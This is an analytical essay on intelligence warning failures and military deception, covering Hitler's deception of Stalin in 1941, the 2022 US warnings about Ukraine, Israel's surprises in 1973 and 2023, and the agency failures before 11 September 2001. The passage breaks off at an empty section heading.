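Whaley argued that Hitler had deliberately misled Stalin, and that neither Stalin's character nor his frightened subordinates were enough to explain the surprise. He sets out the underlying theory in *Stratagem* (Whaley, 1969), a study of more than a hundred military operations. It defines surprise as the victim's own wrong choice among alternatives, so an attacker can cause it in two ways.

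One way to deceive a defender is to multiply the alternatives. If he sees two equally plausible targets, he has a 50% chance of guessing wrong. With three targets the chance is 67%, and with nine it is 89%. But going from three to nine at least triples the planning, false messages and dummy equipment, and it leaves the defender uncertain, so he may sensibly guard against several possibilities. The better method is to persuade him of one false alternative, so that he is, in Whaley's words, "quite certain, very decisive, and wrong". Donald Daniel and Katherine Herbig later named the two methods ambiguity-increasing and ambiguity-decreasing deception. War on the Rocks applies this distinction to electronic warfare, and the US Army has adopted it, according to FAS's *Military Deception*.

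Before Pearl Harbor, the true signals were mixed with other evidence, and better sorting might have helped a little. Better sorting is less likely to help a deceived leader, because he has already made up his mind, wrongly, about which reports are true and has stopped looking.

German deception in 1941 pointed to an invasion of Britain. Germany had seriously planned one in 1940, called Sea Lion. Whaley says Hitler abandoned it that September and the preparations continued as a hoax. In February 1941 the German high command added two operations, Shark and Harpoon, which Ziemke, in *Stalin Deceived*, describes as mock preparations to invade Britain from France and Norway. On 5 June Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister, told his senior staff that the rumours about Russia were wrong and that the invasion of Britain was imminent. On 13 June he published an article hinting that Britain would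 fall within two months, then ostentatiously had the edition withdrawn once foreign correspondents had their copies.

Hitler may have lied to Stalin directly as well. Murphy reprinted two letters, taken from Russian publications, in which Hitler claims he has moved troops east to protect them from British bombing and to hide his preparations against Britain. He gives his word of honour that he will not attack. Steury notes that some will question whether the letters are genuine but finds them hard to dismiss.

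This cover story was effective because it gave observers an innocent reason for the troops they could already see, so no one had to hide them. Whaley writes that German security had failed and that nearly every other detail of Barbarossa had leaked. Even so, each new sighting of German divisions in Poland fit the story.

How much the deception added is less certain. Steury describes it as encouraging what Stalin already believed, in which case he might have been nearly as confident without it. Ziemke calls what the Germans offered foreign observers a "smorgasbord", which sounds more like several alternatives than one. Whaley's best evidence that the deception worked comes from London, where officials had no reason to fear Stalin. In May 1941 General Sir John Dill, the head of the British army, was still warning Churchill that six armoured divisions had to stay in Britain to guard against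 an invasion that Hitler had given up eight months earlier. Churchill disagreed, and in March the South African leader Jan Smuts had already taken the movement of German aircraft to the Balkans as a sign that Hitler had other plans. So the deception could fool some competent people who were free to argue, but not all of them.

### Why more warnings did not help

Steury observes that once Stalin believed in a conspiracy to deceive him, he took the slightest ambiguity in a warning or hint of an ulterior motive as confirmation. This was partly paranoia, but a perfectly logical person can come to read warnings the same way.

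Suppose a leader thinks there is a 10% chance that Germany will attack, a 30% chance that it will not but the British are spreading rumours that it will, and a 60% chance that there is neither an attack nor a British plot. Suppose also that his chance of receiving a warning in a given week is 90% if an attack is coming, 90% if there is a British plot, and 30% if there is neither. These numbers are invented. If the weeks are independent, Bayes' rule gives the following.

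| Weeks with a warning | Attack | British plot | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| 1 | 17% | 50% | 33% |
| 2 | 21% | 64% | 14% |
| 5 | 25% | 75% | 1% |
| 84 | 25% | 75% | 0% |

The warnings rule out the third possibility, but they can't distinguish an attack from a British plot, because they are equally likely under either. No number of warnings can therefore raise the leader's estimate of the chance of an attack above 25%, and each one makes him more convinced of the plot. If he had started with the same 10% estimate but no suspicion of the British, five warnings would have raised it to 96%.

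More evidence does not help when the recipient's existing explanation accounts for it equally well. He needs evidence that his explanation makes unlikely. If the same leader, still putting the chance of an attack at 25%, received three independent reports that were each twice as probable under an attack as under a plot, that chance would rise to 73%. Those three reports would do more than the other 84 together. To find such reports, an intelligence service has to ask what a British plot could not produce and what an army that was only bluffing would not bother to do, and it is dangerous to raise those questions with a dictator who has already made up his mind.

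According to Mallinson, when Stalin's staff woke him with news of the invasion, he still insisted that it could not be Hitler's doing and that German generals must be sabre-rattling. Hours passed before he issued a general order to fight back.

Stalin seems to have learned to trust the sources who had been right. In August, according to Whaley, Soviet agents obtained the German army's plan to advance on Moscow. Stalin believed it and placed his forces accordingly. Hitler then overruled his generals and sent his tanks south towards Kiev. Soviet reconnaissance detected the turn at once, but the Russians took it for a probe in support of the expected attack on Moscow, and the Germans won another huge victory. This time the Germans had used no deception. The agents' report had been accurate, but Stalin's confidence in it was enough to make the Russians misread the evidence that the plan had changed.

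### Misjudgement or refusal

Historians disagree about how far Stalin's mistake was an honest one. Gabriel Gorodetsky takes the more charitable view. He was arguing against the Soviet defector Viktor Suvorov, who claimed that Stalin had been about to attack Germany and that Hitler struck first, but he also rejects the picture of Stalin as a fool. He points out that much of the early testimony came from Soviet marshals who published after Stalin's death and had reason to shift their own responsibility for the disaster onto him, and that historians cannot understand Stalin's decisions without considering his relations with Britain.

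In Gorodetsky's account, as Steury summarises it, Stalin knew that his army was weak and wanted to use the peace to rebuild it. He stationed troops close to the frontier as a show of force, and counted on them and on the territory he had recently annexed as a barrier during the rebuilding. On this account, an alert would have been very risky, since visible mobilisation might have provoked the war he was trying to postpone.

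Murphy had three collections of Soviet documents that Gorodetsky had lacked in 1989. They were selective, but they let him trace what Stalin received, and he concluded that the intelligence services had served Stalin well and that Stalin had refused to listen. Steury agrees and holds Stalin alone responsible, but he thinks Murphy counts too many items as warnings, including German troop movements in July 1940 that may have had nothing to do with an invasion.

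In his master's thesis, *Soviet Intelligence on the Eve of War, 1939-1941*, Czak (2014) found that reporting from the three Soviet intelligence organisations was muddled, conflicting and often easy to discount for most of the period. By the beginning of June 1941, the confusion had gone, and reports from all three showed that Germany was about to invade. He adds that it was probably too late by then to react without the Germans noticing.

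This makes Gorodetsky persuasive about March and April, when a careful reader of the same reports could have agreed with Stalin. He is less persuasive about June. Fear of provoking Hitler was a reason not to mobilise, but a poor reason to leave aircraft exposed on their airfields, since dispersing and camouflaging them would have threatened nobody. A reasoned theory of German intentions also cannot explain how Stalin treated people who questioned it. He had spent years removing officers who might have told him he was wrong.

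### Ukraine, 2022: a warning in public

Before Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, the United States tried to make its warning harder to ignore by publishing it. In early December 2021, American officials disclosed that Russia was planning an offensive with as many as 175,000 troops. On 3 February 2022 they accused Russia of preparing a fake video of a Ukrainian attack to use as a pretext, and on 18 February President Joe Biden said he was convinced that Vladimir Putin had decided to invade and would target Kyiv.

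The French and German governments distrusted American intelligence, but the French also had a substantive argument against the warning. They had seen the same troops as the Americans but disagreed about what Putin would do with them. General Thierry Burkhard, head of the French armed forces, told *Le Monde* in March that French intelligence had thought conquering Ukraine would have a monstrous cost and that the Russians had other options.

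British intelligence in Cairo had made the same kind of inference in March 1941. According to Whaley, it knew almost everything about Erwin Rommel's forces in Libya and reasoned that he would see he was too weak to win and so would not attack. He attacked on 31 March and advanced some 400 miles in two weeks. In both cases, the analysts assumed that the enemy commander would judge his chances as they did.

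Volodymyr Zelensky, Ukraine's president, had different reasons for playing down the American warnings. On 28 January he complained to foreign reporters that talk of imminent war was causing panic and damaging the economy. His officials argued that the Russian force was too small to occupy the country. Russia had also massed troops near the border the previous spring and then withdrawn many of them, and 16 February, which news organisations had reported as a possible invasion date, passed without an invasion. Zelensky told the *Washington Post* in August that a public warning the previous autumn would have cost Ukraine $7 billion a month. It is therefore hard to tell how much he doubted the warnings and how much he was trying to prevent panic and economic damage.

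The doubters were right that the Russian force was too small, and its advance on Kyiv failed with heavy losses. But they wrongly assumed that Putin knew it was too small. Their explanation, like Stalin's belief that Hitler would avoid a second front, depended on the enemy making a sound decision, which no one could confirm from photographs of tanks.

The warning accomplished a good deal, although it did not deter Putin or persuade everyone. American officials described Russia's pretexts in advance, which made them much less useful when Russia tried them. Governments that believed the warning had months to prepare sanctions, and they announced the first large packages within days of the invasion. They might have agreed on sanctions anyway after so open an attack, but probably more slowly. Britain began flying anti-tank weapons to Ukraine on 17 January, eleven days before Zelensky asked foreigners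 to stop spreading panic. The Americans had warned many governments, so those that were convinced could act while the others were still arguing. A warning to Moscow in 1941 was useless unless Stalin believed it, because only he could order the Soviet army to prepare.

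## Israel, 1973 and 2023: a warning system reformed and surprised again

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973, Yom Kippur, the holiest day of the Jewish year. Israel drove them back within three weeks but lost more than 2,500 soldiers, and it then reformed its intelligence services to prevent another surprise. On 7 October 2023, Hamas, the Islamist group that ruled Gaza, broke through the border fence and killed about 1,200 people, according to the BBC's *Israel's military failed to protect civilians*. The two attacks are the closest thing this field has to a test of whether reforms prevent surprise, because Israel had studied the 1973 failure for half a century.

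### What Egypt was supposed to need

In 1973 Israel's leaders got their estimates of Arab intentions from Aman, the military intelligence directorate, under Major General Eli Zeira. Aman assumed that Egypt would not go to war until it had aircraft that could strike deep inside Israel and enough Scud missiles to deter Israel from striking deep inside Egypt, and that Syria would not go to war without Egypt. Israelis call this assumption the *conceptzia*, or concept. Since Egypt lacked these weapons, Aman expected no war for several years (Hanauer and Connell, *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views*, 2024).

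This assumption had once been sound. It came from good sources on what the Egyptian president, Anwar Sadat, thought he needed to win back the Sinai peninsula, which Israel had captured in 1967. But in October 1972 Sadat told his generals to prepare for a limited war with the weapons they had. He wanted to cross the Suez Canal, hold ground on the far side and force Israel to negotiate. Israeli analysts were right that Egypt could not reconquer Sinai, but Sadat was no longer trying to.

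The assumption also determined where Aman looked. According to Copple, Zeira watched the airfields because Egyptian doctrine called for opening a war with air strikes. But the Egyptians had concluded that they would lose too many aircraft that way, so they planned to send ground troops across the canal first.

Those troops were easy to see, but Egypt had held exercises by the canal every year since the late 1960s, partly to get Israel used to them. About a week before the war, Egypt announced that it was calling up reservists for that autumn's exercise, and on 4 October it announced that 20,000 of them could go home. Aman could fit nearly everything it saw into this pattern. But on the evening of 4 October, the Soviet Union decided to start flying its advisers' families out of Egypt and Syria, though an exercise would not have put them in danger. Aman's analysts had no good explanation for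 the flights, but they still rated the probability of war as low.

Bar (2025), in *Intelligence and the "Unknown Unknown"*, writes that American intelligence accepted Israel's view that the troops were on exercise and passed it back to Israel, where it looked like independent confirmation. He adds that Israel did not activate some of its means of collecting intelligence until the war had started.

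Early on 6 October an Egyptian source told the head of Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, that the attack would come that day. Israel began a partial call-up of its reserves that morning, but its war plans had assumed at least 48 hours' notice.

### The alert of May 1973

In April and May 1973, Israel had already received warnings that Egypt would attack within weeks. Zeira thought this very unlikely, but the chief of staff, David Elazar, overruled him and ordered a partial mobilisation and a heightened alert, which lasted until August. No attack came, and the alert appeared to have been unnecessary. It was also expensive, although published figures for its cost differ.

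It also raised Zeira's standing. When he again said in October that war was unlikely, his listeners remembered that he had been right in May and that the people who disagreed with him had spent a lot of money preparing for a war that didn't come. A second mobilisation would have cost as much as the first, and anyone who proposed it had to explain why this time was different.

The May alert was weaker evidence against Israel's sources than it seemed. Sadat later said that he had meant to attack that month and had postponed. If so, the spring warnings were accurate when Israel received them, like the reports of Hitler's first date for Barbarossa. The alert gave Israel reason to trust its sources less only if Egypt had never intended to attack, and in the summer of 1973 Israel could not tell whether it had.

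### The Agranat reforms

After the war the government appointed a commission under Shimon Agranat, the president of the Supreme Court. It found that Aman had ample warning and explained it away, and it recommended that Zeira and Elazar lose their posts. It cleared the prime minister, Golda Meir, and the defence minister, Moshe Dayan, of direct responsibility. Meir Amit, a former head of Mossad, thought at the time that the country was making intelligence a scapegoat. *50 years and one day* (Milshtein, 2026) quotes him as saying that accurate information is worth very little if people misinterpret it.

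The commission also noticed that Aman's estimate had been the only one to reach the national leadership. It wanted leaders to hear rival views, so it recommended strengthening the Foreign Ministry's research and giving Mossad a larger role in making its own assessments, according to The Jerusalem Post. The army set up a review department inside Aman to argue against the prevailing estimate. Israelis call it Ipcha Mistabra, an Aramaic phrase meaning roughly "the opposite is likely".

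Bar, a former Israeli intelligence officer, recalls that the agencies then competed to challenge each other's assumptions. He suspects they often did it to get politicians' attention, but thinks the assessments improved anyway. Roll (2025) is more critical in *Who Should Provide Strategic Warning to Israel?*, writing that Aman remained dominant and that every public commission that later examined the question again pointed to the lack of competing analysis. He attributes this to institutions that resisted change and politicians who did not insist on it.

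### Betts's case that failure is inevitable

Four years after the commission's first report, the American political scientist Richard Betts argued in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978) that no reform of this kind could end surprise. He thought major failures came less from analysts who missed the evidence than from leaders who dismissed correct estimates. The usual remedies, he argued, either demand more time than leaders have or create new problems while solving old ones.

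Worst-case analysis, for example, means treating every ambiguous build-up as a coming attack. Elazar came close to this in May 1973. It cost money, and by October it had hurt his credibility. If a government did this every autumn, its public and army would soon stop reacting to alerts.

Rival assessments have a different drawback. A minister with four estimates needs longer to read them and decide, which matters most in the last days before a war. If the estimates conflict, he can also choose the one he already agreed with. Rivals help only if they make different mistakes. Suppose that three agencies each miss one attack in five. If their errors are independent, all three will miss only one attack in 125. If half of each agency's misses come from a belief that all three share, they will all miss about one attack in ten.

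If a devil's advocate unit must argue against every estimate, it will object before every attack and also before every quiet week, so a leader learns nothing from the fact that it objected. He has to read and judge the argument itself, which he has no time to do. Suppose instead that an analyst is free to agree, and objects before 80% of surprises but only 10% of the time otherwise (these figures are invented). Her objection should raise a leader's estimate of the danger from 1% to about 7.5% before he reads it.

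Even getting leaders to listen carries a risk, because an intelligence service they trust does more damage when it is wrong. *Lessons from Israel's Intelligence Reforms* (Kuperwasser, 2007) gives an insider's account of another round of reforms that Aman carried out from the late 1990s. Analysts moved closer to decision-makers, gave policy recommendations and sent them material almost in real time. Kuperwasser recognised that analysts also need some distance to stay objective. In JNS's *I was caught by surprise on Oct. 7*, a lieutenant colonel who served in Aman for 18 years writes that intelligence had become "a kind of crystal ball" that gave policymakers confidence.

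The same officer denies that the failure of 2023 was inevitable. He borrows a principle from an Israeli inquiry into a helicopter disaster, that accidents have causes, and calls 7 October a preventable chain of failures. This is compatible with much of what Betts wrote. Airlines cannot promise that no aircraft will ever crash, but investigators can usually find how a particular crash could have been prevented, and the industry has made crashes rare by fixing the problems they find. Betts's argument shows that some surprises will still occur, but it does not show how rare they could become or excuse any particular one.

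Hanauer and Connell have more faith in training. They believe that structured techniques, such as playing the enemy's part or working backwards from an imagined disaster, would have equipped Israeli analysts to resist the conventional view. They cite a RAND study which found that American intelligence reports written with such techniques covered a wider range of outcomes. That is useful, but it does not necessarily make the judgements more accurate or ensure that anyone reads the reports. Levite concluded from comparing Pearl Harbor with Midway that better evidence can succeed where better reasoning cannot. Few defenders have ever had evidence as good as what Israel obtained in 2022.

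### The plan and the warnings

According to DW, Hamas began to discuss a large-scale attack after its war with Israel in 2014, and Yahya Sinwar developed the plan after he became its leader in Gaza in 2017. Aman obtained a 40-page copy, which Israeli officers code-named Jericho Wall. In Hanauer and Connell's summary of the plan, Hamas would attack on a Jewish holiday or sabbath, use drones to disable cameras and communications, and then storm military bases and kibbutzim, the farming villages near the border. Hamas carried out almost exactly this plan on 7 October 2023, which was both a sabbath and a holiday.

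The heads of military intelligence and of Southern Command, which is responsible for Gaza, were briefed on the plan in May 2022. In July the intelligence officer of the Gaza Division told senior officers that such an invasion was the gravest threat they faced. But Herzi Halevi, chief of staff by the time of the attack, first heard of the plan two weeks after the war began, Ynetnews reports.

Those who did know about it considered it beyond Hamas's abilities. Israel's new concept was that Hamas could not mount a large ground attack and did not want to, because it was benefiting from work permits and foreign money. According to FDD (2025), the army's own inquiry found that intelligence officers thought a short war in May 2021 had deterred Hamas, and saw Sinwar as a pragmatist. There was some evidence for this, since Hamas had stayed out of the fighting when Israel fought Islamic Jihad, a smaller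 group in Gaza, in August 2022 and May 2023.

In July 2023 a non-commissioned officer in Unit 8200, Aman's signals intelligence unit, reported that battalions of Hamas's elite force were drilling twice a week, apparently to seize kibbutzim. The Israeli press calls her V. She wrote that "this is a plan designed to start a war", and several colleagues agreed. A senior officer in the unit replied that the scenario was "completely imaginary" and that they needed to separate what Hamas was doing for show from what was realistic. Shortly before the attack she wrote again, telling the intelligence chief of the Gaza Division and other senior officers that Hamas's forces had practised Jericho Wall in training and could carry it out on command.

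The reply had some basis, since armed groups do stage exercises for propaganda and Hamas had exercised before without attacking. But "for show", like "exercise" in 1973, could explain any amount of drilling. V. had noticed that the drills matched a specific secret plan. Hamas did not know that the Israelis had a copy, so it had little reason to rehearse the plan's details for show.

Young women conscripts who watched the border through cameras reported much the same activity. They saw people approach the fence with maps, at first once or twice a week and later almost constantly. According to press reports that Hanauer and Connell collected, the conscripts' superiors told them in one case that the people were farmers, and a senior commander threatened one conscript with a court martial if she went on talking nonsense.

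Between the evening of 5 October and two hours before the attack, Hamas members gradually activated 45 Israeli SIM cards, which would give them better telephone connections inside Israel, according to Shin Bet findings reported by Michigan Public (2025). Agents of Shin Bet, the domestic security service, dismissed the cards because a similar number had become active at the same time a year earlier and nothing had happened. Yet Ynetnews reports that Hamas had first planned to invade during the autumn holidays of 2022 and postponed to improve its forces' readiness, so the earlier activation may have been part of preparations for a real attack. If it was, Israel again stopped trusting a good indicator because the enemy had changed the date of its attack.

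Shin Bet sent out an alert at 3.03 a.m. on 7 October, noting that the signs could point to an offensive, and sent a small team south. Halevi, woken in the night, told Aman to re-examine the evidence without assuming that Hamas was uninterested in war. Hanauer and Connell know of no earlier request by a senior leader for an alternative analysis of Gaza. The attack began at 6.29. Aman had thought that Hamas might get a few dozen fighters across the border, but about 5,500 attackers crossed through 114 breaches in the fence, according to JNS's *IDF presents internal probes of Oct. 7 failures*.

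### The inquiries up to 2026

The army published a 19-page account in February 2025. The Center for Israel Education (2025) lists its findings and notes that three repeat Agranat's: the army underestimated the enemy's intentions and capabilities, missed warning signs, and was unprepared to fight. The report also criticised heavy reliance on surveillance technology and the lack of any critical internal review of estimates, the fault Agranat's review department was meant to correct.

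Roni Numa, a retired major general who investigated the failures, also focuses mainly on reliance on technology in Israel National News' *October 7th massacre* (2026). Israel had spent $1.5 billion on a wall along the border with sensors and remote-controlled guns. In 2021 Unit 8200 cut its staff working on Gaza and stopped collecting intelligence there at night and on weekends. At the end of that year the army closed its unit for monitoring Arabic social media. Hamas knocked out the border sensors first, as its plan had specified. Hanauer and Connell observe that even working sensors could have given only a few minutes' notice.

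Lieutenant General Eyal Zamir, Halevi's successor, closed the army's investigations on 4 October 2026. He gave V. a certificate of appreciation and told his commanders that the army must not tolerate "people-pleasing discourse" or the suppression of critical thinking, according to JNS's *IDF chief says Oct. 7 probes concluded, vows larger military* (2026).

The army and Shin Bet investigated themselves, and neither could judge the politicians who set their priorities. Three years after the attack, Israel still had no state commission like the one Agranat led. Helm (2026), in *Will Israelis ever find out what failures led to October 7 rampage?*, reports critics' fears that evidence will disappear and testimony become confused. Hanauer and Connell place much of the blame on civilian leaders, who ranked Iran, Hezbollah and the West Bank above Gaza, and on defence and intelligence chiefs, who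 did not question their own assumptions. The case against the civilian leaders remains less certain because no body with the power to summon ministers and read their papers has investigated them.

### What became of the reforms

The review department had decayed, and by 2023 it consisted of one civilian employee and a few reservists. Its head still warned senior officials that Hamas would soon start a confrontation. He did so in writing on 21 and 26 September, in a speech on the 26th, and in a presentation to the head of military intelligence on the 27th, ten days before the attack. Nobody acted on the warnings. Hanauer and Connell doubt that a larger staff would have changed this, and they are probably right, because the unit had already reached the correct conclusion and delivered it to someone who could act on it.

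But he had given only strategic warning, and it came from an office whose job was to disagree. Judging his listeners' response fairly would also require knowing how many of the unit's earlier warnings were not borne out.

Competing assessments fared worse. The lieutenant colonel writes that Aman, Shin Bet and Mossad all failed to understand what Hamas intended. Mossad was not responsible for Gaza, and Shin Bet had few informants left there, so Aman had no real rival in assessing Hamas. American intelligence was no better a check than in 1973. The Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *No End to National Security Surprises* (2024) notes that the main American threat assessment of February 2023 did not mention Hamas, and suggests that Washington may have been relying on the Israelis to warn of an attack.

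Uri Bar-Joseph, a historian of the 1973 war, told Milshtein that conformity was worse in 2023. In 1973 many people inside Aman saw the danger and Zeira ignored them, whereas in 2023 most of the directorate was wrong. In the lower ranks, V. and the border observers did dissent, but they seem to have had fewer allies higher up than the dissenters of 1973.

So the review department decayed and leaders then bypassed it, while real competition between agencies never fully existed where it was needed. This excuses the reforms' designers only a little. Betts had predicted that leaders would dismiss correct estimates, and Agranat's remedies gave dissenters a way to be heard without requiring anything of the people who heard them. A stronger rule might have required a test whenever the review department objected in writing. Israel had the enemy's plan, and Hanauer and Connell suggest the obvious test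 of playing it out as a war game to see whether Hamas could carry it out. This would have taken some officers a few days. The war games might also have become a ritual in time, but they would have made someone examine the claim that the plan was beyond Hamas, on which all the reassurance depended.

### Plans that wait for certainty

Copple draws a different lesson, more for planners than for analysts. She describes a meeting at which American officers agreed that their war plan should define "unambiguous warning" but argued for more than 90 minutes without settling on a definition. A plan that starts only after such a warning depends on something the planners themselves cannot define. She wants planners to accept that warning will be ambiguous and to tie preparations to the enemy's posture and readiness for war.

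Both Israeli cases fit her argument. In 1973 the defence of Sinai depended on reserves who needed two days to arrive, so it required two days' warning from Aman. In 2023 a Shin Bet informant in Gaza reported that Hamas would attack in the week after Yom Kippur. The managers who handled his report considered him credible but did not pass it to their superiors, because they expected to receive more intelligence if an attack were close.

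Even small preparations would have helped. Lieutenant Colonel Meir Ohayon, whose battalion was among the first to respond, said afterwards that with one hour's warning he could have closed the roads, alerted the village security squads and had all his soldiers equipped and outside. The soldiers at Paga, an outpost near Kibbutz Be'eri, carried out their usual dawn stand-to that morning. But their superiors had prepared them mainly for disturbances at the fence, and when the rockets came they went into a fortified dining hall, as they were supposed to. Ynetnews' *IDF probe* reports that they had never trained for a large raid. Eighteen soldiers died in the fighting in that area. An alert during the night would have helped them less than it would have helped troops who had trained for such a raid.

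Copple says less about the burden of acting on ambiguous warning, and Betts's objection also applies to her remedy. Egypt held exercises by the canal every autumn, and Israel could not have mobilised each time. Weak evidence more easily justifies smaller precautions. Practising against a captured plan, restoring night-time intelligence collection on Gaza or waking a few more commanders on 7 October would all have been minor steps compared with a mobilisation.

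Zamir has chosen a more expensive course. He wants a larger army with wider margins and a strategy of readiness for a war that begins by surprise. Such an army would depend less on intelligence, but Israel would have to pay for it every year, including years without a war.

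## 11 September 2001: warnings divided among agencies

Whereas one agency's mistaken assumption shaped nearly every Israeli estimate of the enemy, the United States in 2001 had thirteen intelligence agencies and no official with real authority over all of them. On 11 September, nineteen members of al-Qaeda, the Islamist network that Osama bin Laden led from Afghanistan, hijacked four airliners and killed nearly 3,000 people. They flew two of the planes into the World Trade Center in New York and one into the Pentagon, and crashed the fourth in Pennsylvania when its passengers fought back.

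The government had had strategic warning for years. In a July 1995 national intelligence estimate, the intelligence agencies jointly predicted terrorist attacks inside the United States and listed the White House, the Capitol, Wall Street and civil aviation among the vulnerable targets, according to *Foresight-and Hindsight*, a chapter of the 9/11 Commission's 2004 report. In December 1998 George Tenet, who ran the CIA and nominally led the other agencies, declared war on bin Laden in a memo. Several agencies also held fragments of information that might have become tactical warning, but most never reached anyone who could combine them.

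### Two hijackers known to the CIA

In January 2000 CIA officers watched a meeting of al-Qaeda members in Kuala Lumpur. They photographed one of them, Khalid al-Mihdhar, and learned his passport number and that he had a multiple-entry US visa. They told neither the FBI, which was responsible for terrorists inside the United States, nor the State Department, whose watchlist might have stopped him at the border. Mihdhar flew on to Bangkok, where the CIA lost him. In March, officials there reported by cable that a companion, Nawaf al-Hazmi, had left for Los Angeles on 15 January. Several people in the CIA's bin Laden unit opened the cable but did not act on it. Mihdhar had entered the United States with Hazmi, and both were using their real names.

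*The System Was Blinking Red*, another chapter of the 9/11 Commission's report, takes one explanation from a CIA officer it calls John. He compared the agency to a team playing zone defence, in which each player guards an area instead of an opponent. CIA desk officers were responsible for places, so nobody had to follow a suspect who left one. FBI agents did pursue individuals, but only those they knew about. In *Spying Blind* (2007), the political scientist Amy Zegart adds the simpler reason that the CIA had no habit of putting al-Qaeda members on the watchlist and no formal training in doing so. The National Security Agency, which intercepts communications, could have worked out Hazmi's full name from its own database, but it waited for a request and did not receive one.

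In October 2000 al-Qaeda bombed the American destroyer *Cole* in Yemen. Three months later an informant shared by the CIA and FBI recognised Khallad, who had helped direct the bombing, in a photograph from Kuala Lumpur. This linked Mihdhar to a man the FBI was hunting, but the FBI did not find out. Its agent at the interviews could not understand the informant's languages, and the CIA officer usually did not translate. The CIA recorded the identification in an internal report that the agent could not see.

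On 11 June 2001 the FBI's *Cole* investigators in New York met an FBI analyst and a CIA analyst, whom the Commission calls Jane and Dave. Jane showed them three of the photographs, and the investigators asked why anyone had been following these people. She had NSA reports that would have helped, but a notice on them barred her from showing them to criminal investigators without the Justice Department's permission. Dave knew about Mihdhar's visa, Hazmi's flight and Khallad. He later said he did not mention them because he had no authority to answer FBI questions about CIA information. Jane assumed he would have spoken up if he had known the answers. Two days later Mihdhar obtained a new visa, and on 4 July he flew to New York.

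An FBI analyst working at the CIA put the old cables together on 21 August, in a review that John had asked her to do in her free time. Both men were on the watchlist by the 24th, but they were already in the country. Jane's request for a search for Mihdhar reached the New York office on the 28th, marked "routine", which allowed 30 days. One of the *Cole* agents wanted to join the search, but Jane told him he could not because of "the wall", the rules separating intelligence from criminal investigations. He wrote back that "someday someone will die". She had misunderstood the rules, and he could have searched for Mihdhar as part of the existing *Cole* case. The New York office instead gave the job to an agent who had never handled a counterterrorism lead, and he asked the Los Angeles office for help on 11 September.

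Hardly anyone involved behaved outrageously. But if a report has to pass through seven people and each passes it on nine times out of ten, it arrives only 48% of the time. If two reports make sense only together, and each goes through its own chain of seven people, both arrive only 23% of the time.

The Commission doubts that the watchlist alone would have prevented the attacks, since neither Mihdhar nor Hazmi was a pilot and al-Qaeda replaced recruits who failed to get into the country. But it thinks that if agents had found the two men in late August, they could have held them for immigration violations or as witnesses in the *Cole* case, and that this might have derailed the plot. Many FBI witnesses disagreed, saying agents could only have followed the men onto the planes.

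### Two reports about student pilots

The FBI also failed to share information internally. In July 2001 an agent in Phoenix wrote to headquarters that bin Laden might be sending students to American flying schools. He had noticed that many people of interest to investigators were attending such schools in Arizona, and he recommended listing the schools, contacting them, checking visa records and consulting the other intelligence agencies. He addressed the memo to the managers of two headquarters units, but neither saw it until after the attacks. Two agents in New York also received it, but their office took no action. The Commission does not think the memo would have exposed the plot, because the agent was worried mainly about bombs on aircraft, but it might have made headquarters take the next report more seriously.

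That report came from Minneapolis in August. A French citizen, Zacarias Moussaoui, had enrolled at a flight academy to practise on a Boeing 747 simulator although he knew little about flying. He could not plausibly explain the $32,000 in his bank account. The agent on the case suspected him of planning a hijacking, and immigration officers arrested him for overstaying his visa. To search his laptop under foreign intelligence law, the FBI had to connect him to a foreign power, which could include a terrorist organisation. French officials linked him to a rebel leader in Chechnya, but FBI headquarters did not consider that enough. When a Minneapolis supervisor said that he was trying to stop someone from flying a plane into the World Trade Center, an agent at headquarters replied that this was not going to happen.

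Better evidence about Moussaoui was available from Ahmed Ressam, who was in an American prison and cooperating with investigators. A customs agent had caught him in December 1999 with explosives meant for Los Angeles airport. Ressam recognised Moussaoui from the Afghan training camps, but the FBI learned this only after the attacks.

News of Moussaoui's arrest reached senior officials sooner at the CIA than at the FBI. On 23 August Tenet received a briefing entitled "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly". He thought of it as an FBI case and did not raise it with the FBI or the White House. The FBI's acting director, Thomas Pickard, did not hear about Moussaoui or the search for Mihdhar and Hazmi until 11 September. FBI headquarters notified the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates airlines, about the case but left out the Minneapolis agent's belief that Moussaoui planned to hijack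 an aircraft.

### The summer's alarms and the briefing of 6 August

None of these officials connected their own cases with the alarm among their superiors. By late June 2001 intelligence reports were predicting "spectacular" attacks within days or weeks. The reports seldom gave a location, and the locations they did give were abroad. The government responded vigorously overseas. Navy ships left port in Bahrain, the State Department closed the embassy in Yemen, and operations against suspected al-Qaeda cells involved twenty countries. The deputy secretary of defence, Paul Wolfowitz, questioned the reporting, and there was a suspicion that bin Laden was only trying to study American reactions. Tenet replied that the evidence was convincing. But 4 July, the date many officials feared most, passed quietly, and later that month the surge in reports stopped.

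Agencies did much less within the United States. On 5 July the CIA briefed officials from the FAA, the immigration service, the Coast Guard and other domestic agencies. The attendees understood that they could tell their superiors but could not send out warnings, although a White House official remembered asking them to do what they could. The immigration service's representative asked for a summary to share with field offices and never got one. On 19 July Pickard told the heads of the FBI's field offices to have teams ready to collect evidence after an attack, but did not ask them to look for plotters. The 9/11 Commission wrote, "No one was looking for a foreign threat to domestic targets." Foreign intelligence agencies were watching for attacks overseas, and domestic agencies were waiting for signs of terrorists already settled in the country.

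President George W. Bush had asked his briefers several times whether any of the threats pointed to the United States. The CIA answered on 6 August with an article in his daily brief entitled "Bin Ladin Determined To Strike in US". It was the brief's 36th item that year about bin Laden or al-Qaeda, and the first about an attack inside the country. Most of the article described events between 1997 and 1999, but it also mentioned activity "consistent with preparations for hijackings" and about 70 FBI investigations related to bin Laden. The investigations reassured Bush, but the CIA had merely repeated what the FBI had told it about them.

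The briefing gave Bush strategic warning without the few specific facts that might have justified an urgent response, because officials lower down had not passed them on. It did not mention the Phoenix memo, which the CIA had not seen, or Mihdhar's visa and Hazmi's arrival, which were in the CIA's own files. The Hill's *Blaming the bureaucrats first* quotes Zegart calling the briefing a "tragically shoddy piece of intelligence analysis". Critics of Bush often cite it as the warning he ignored. He and his advisers could have asked what the 70 investigations had found, and the Commission found no sign that they discussed an attack at home again before September.

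### The Commission's four failures

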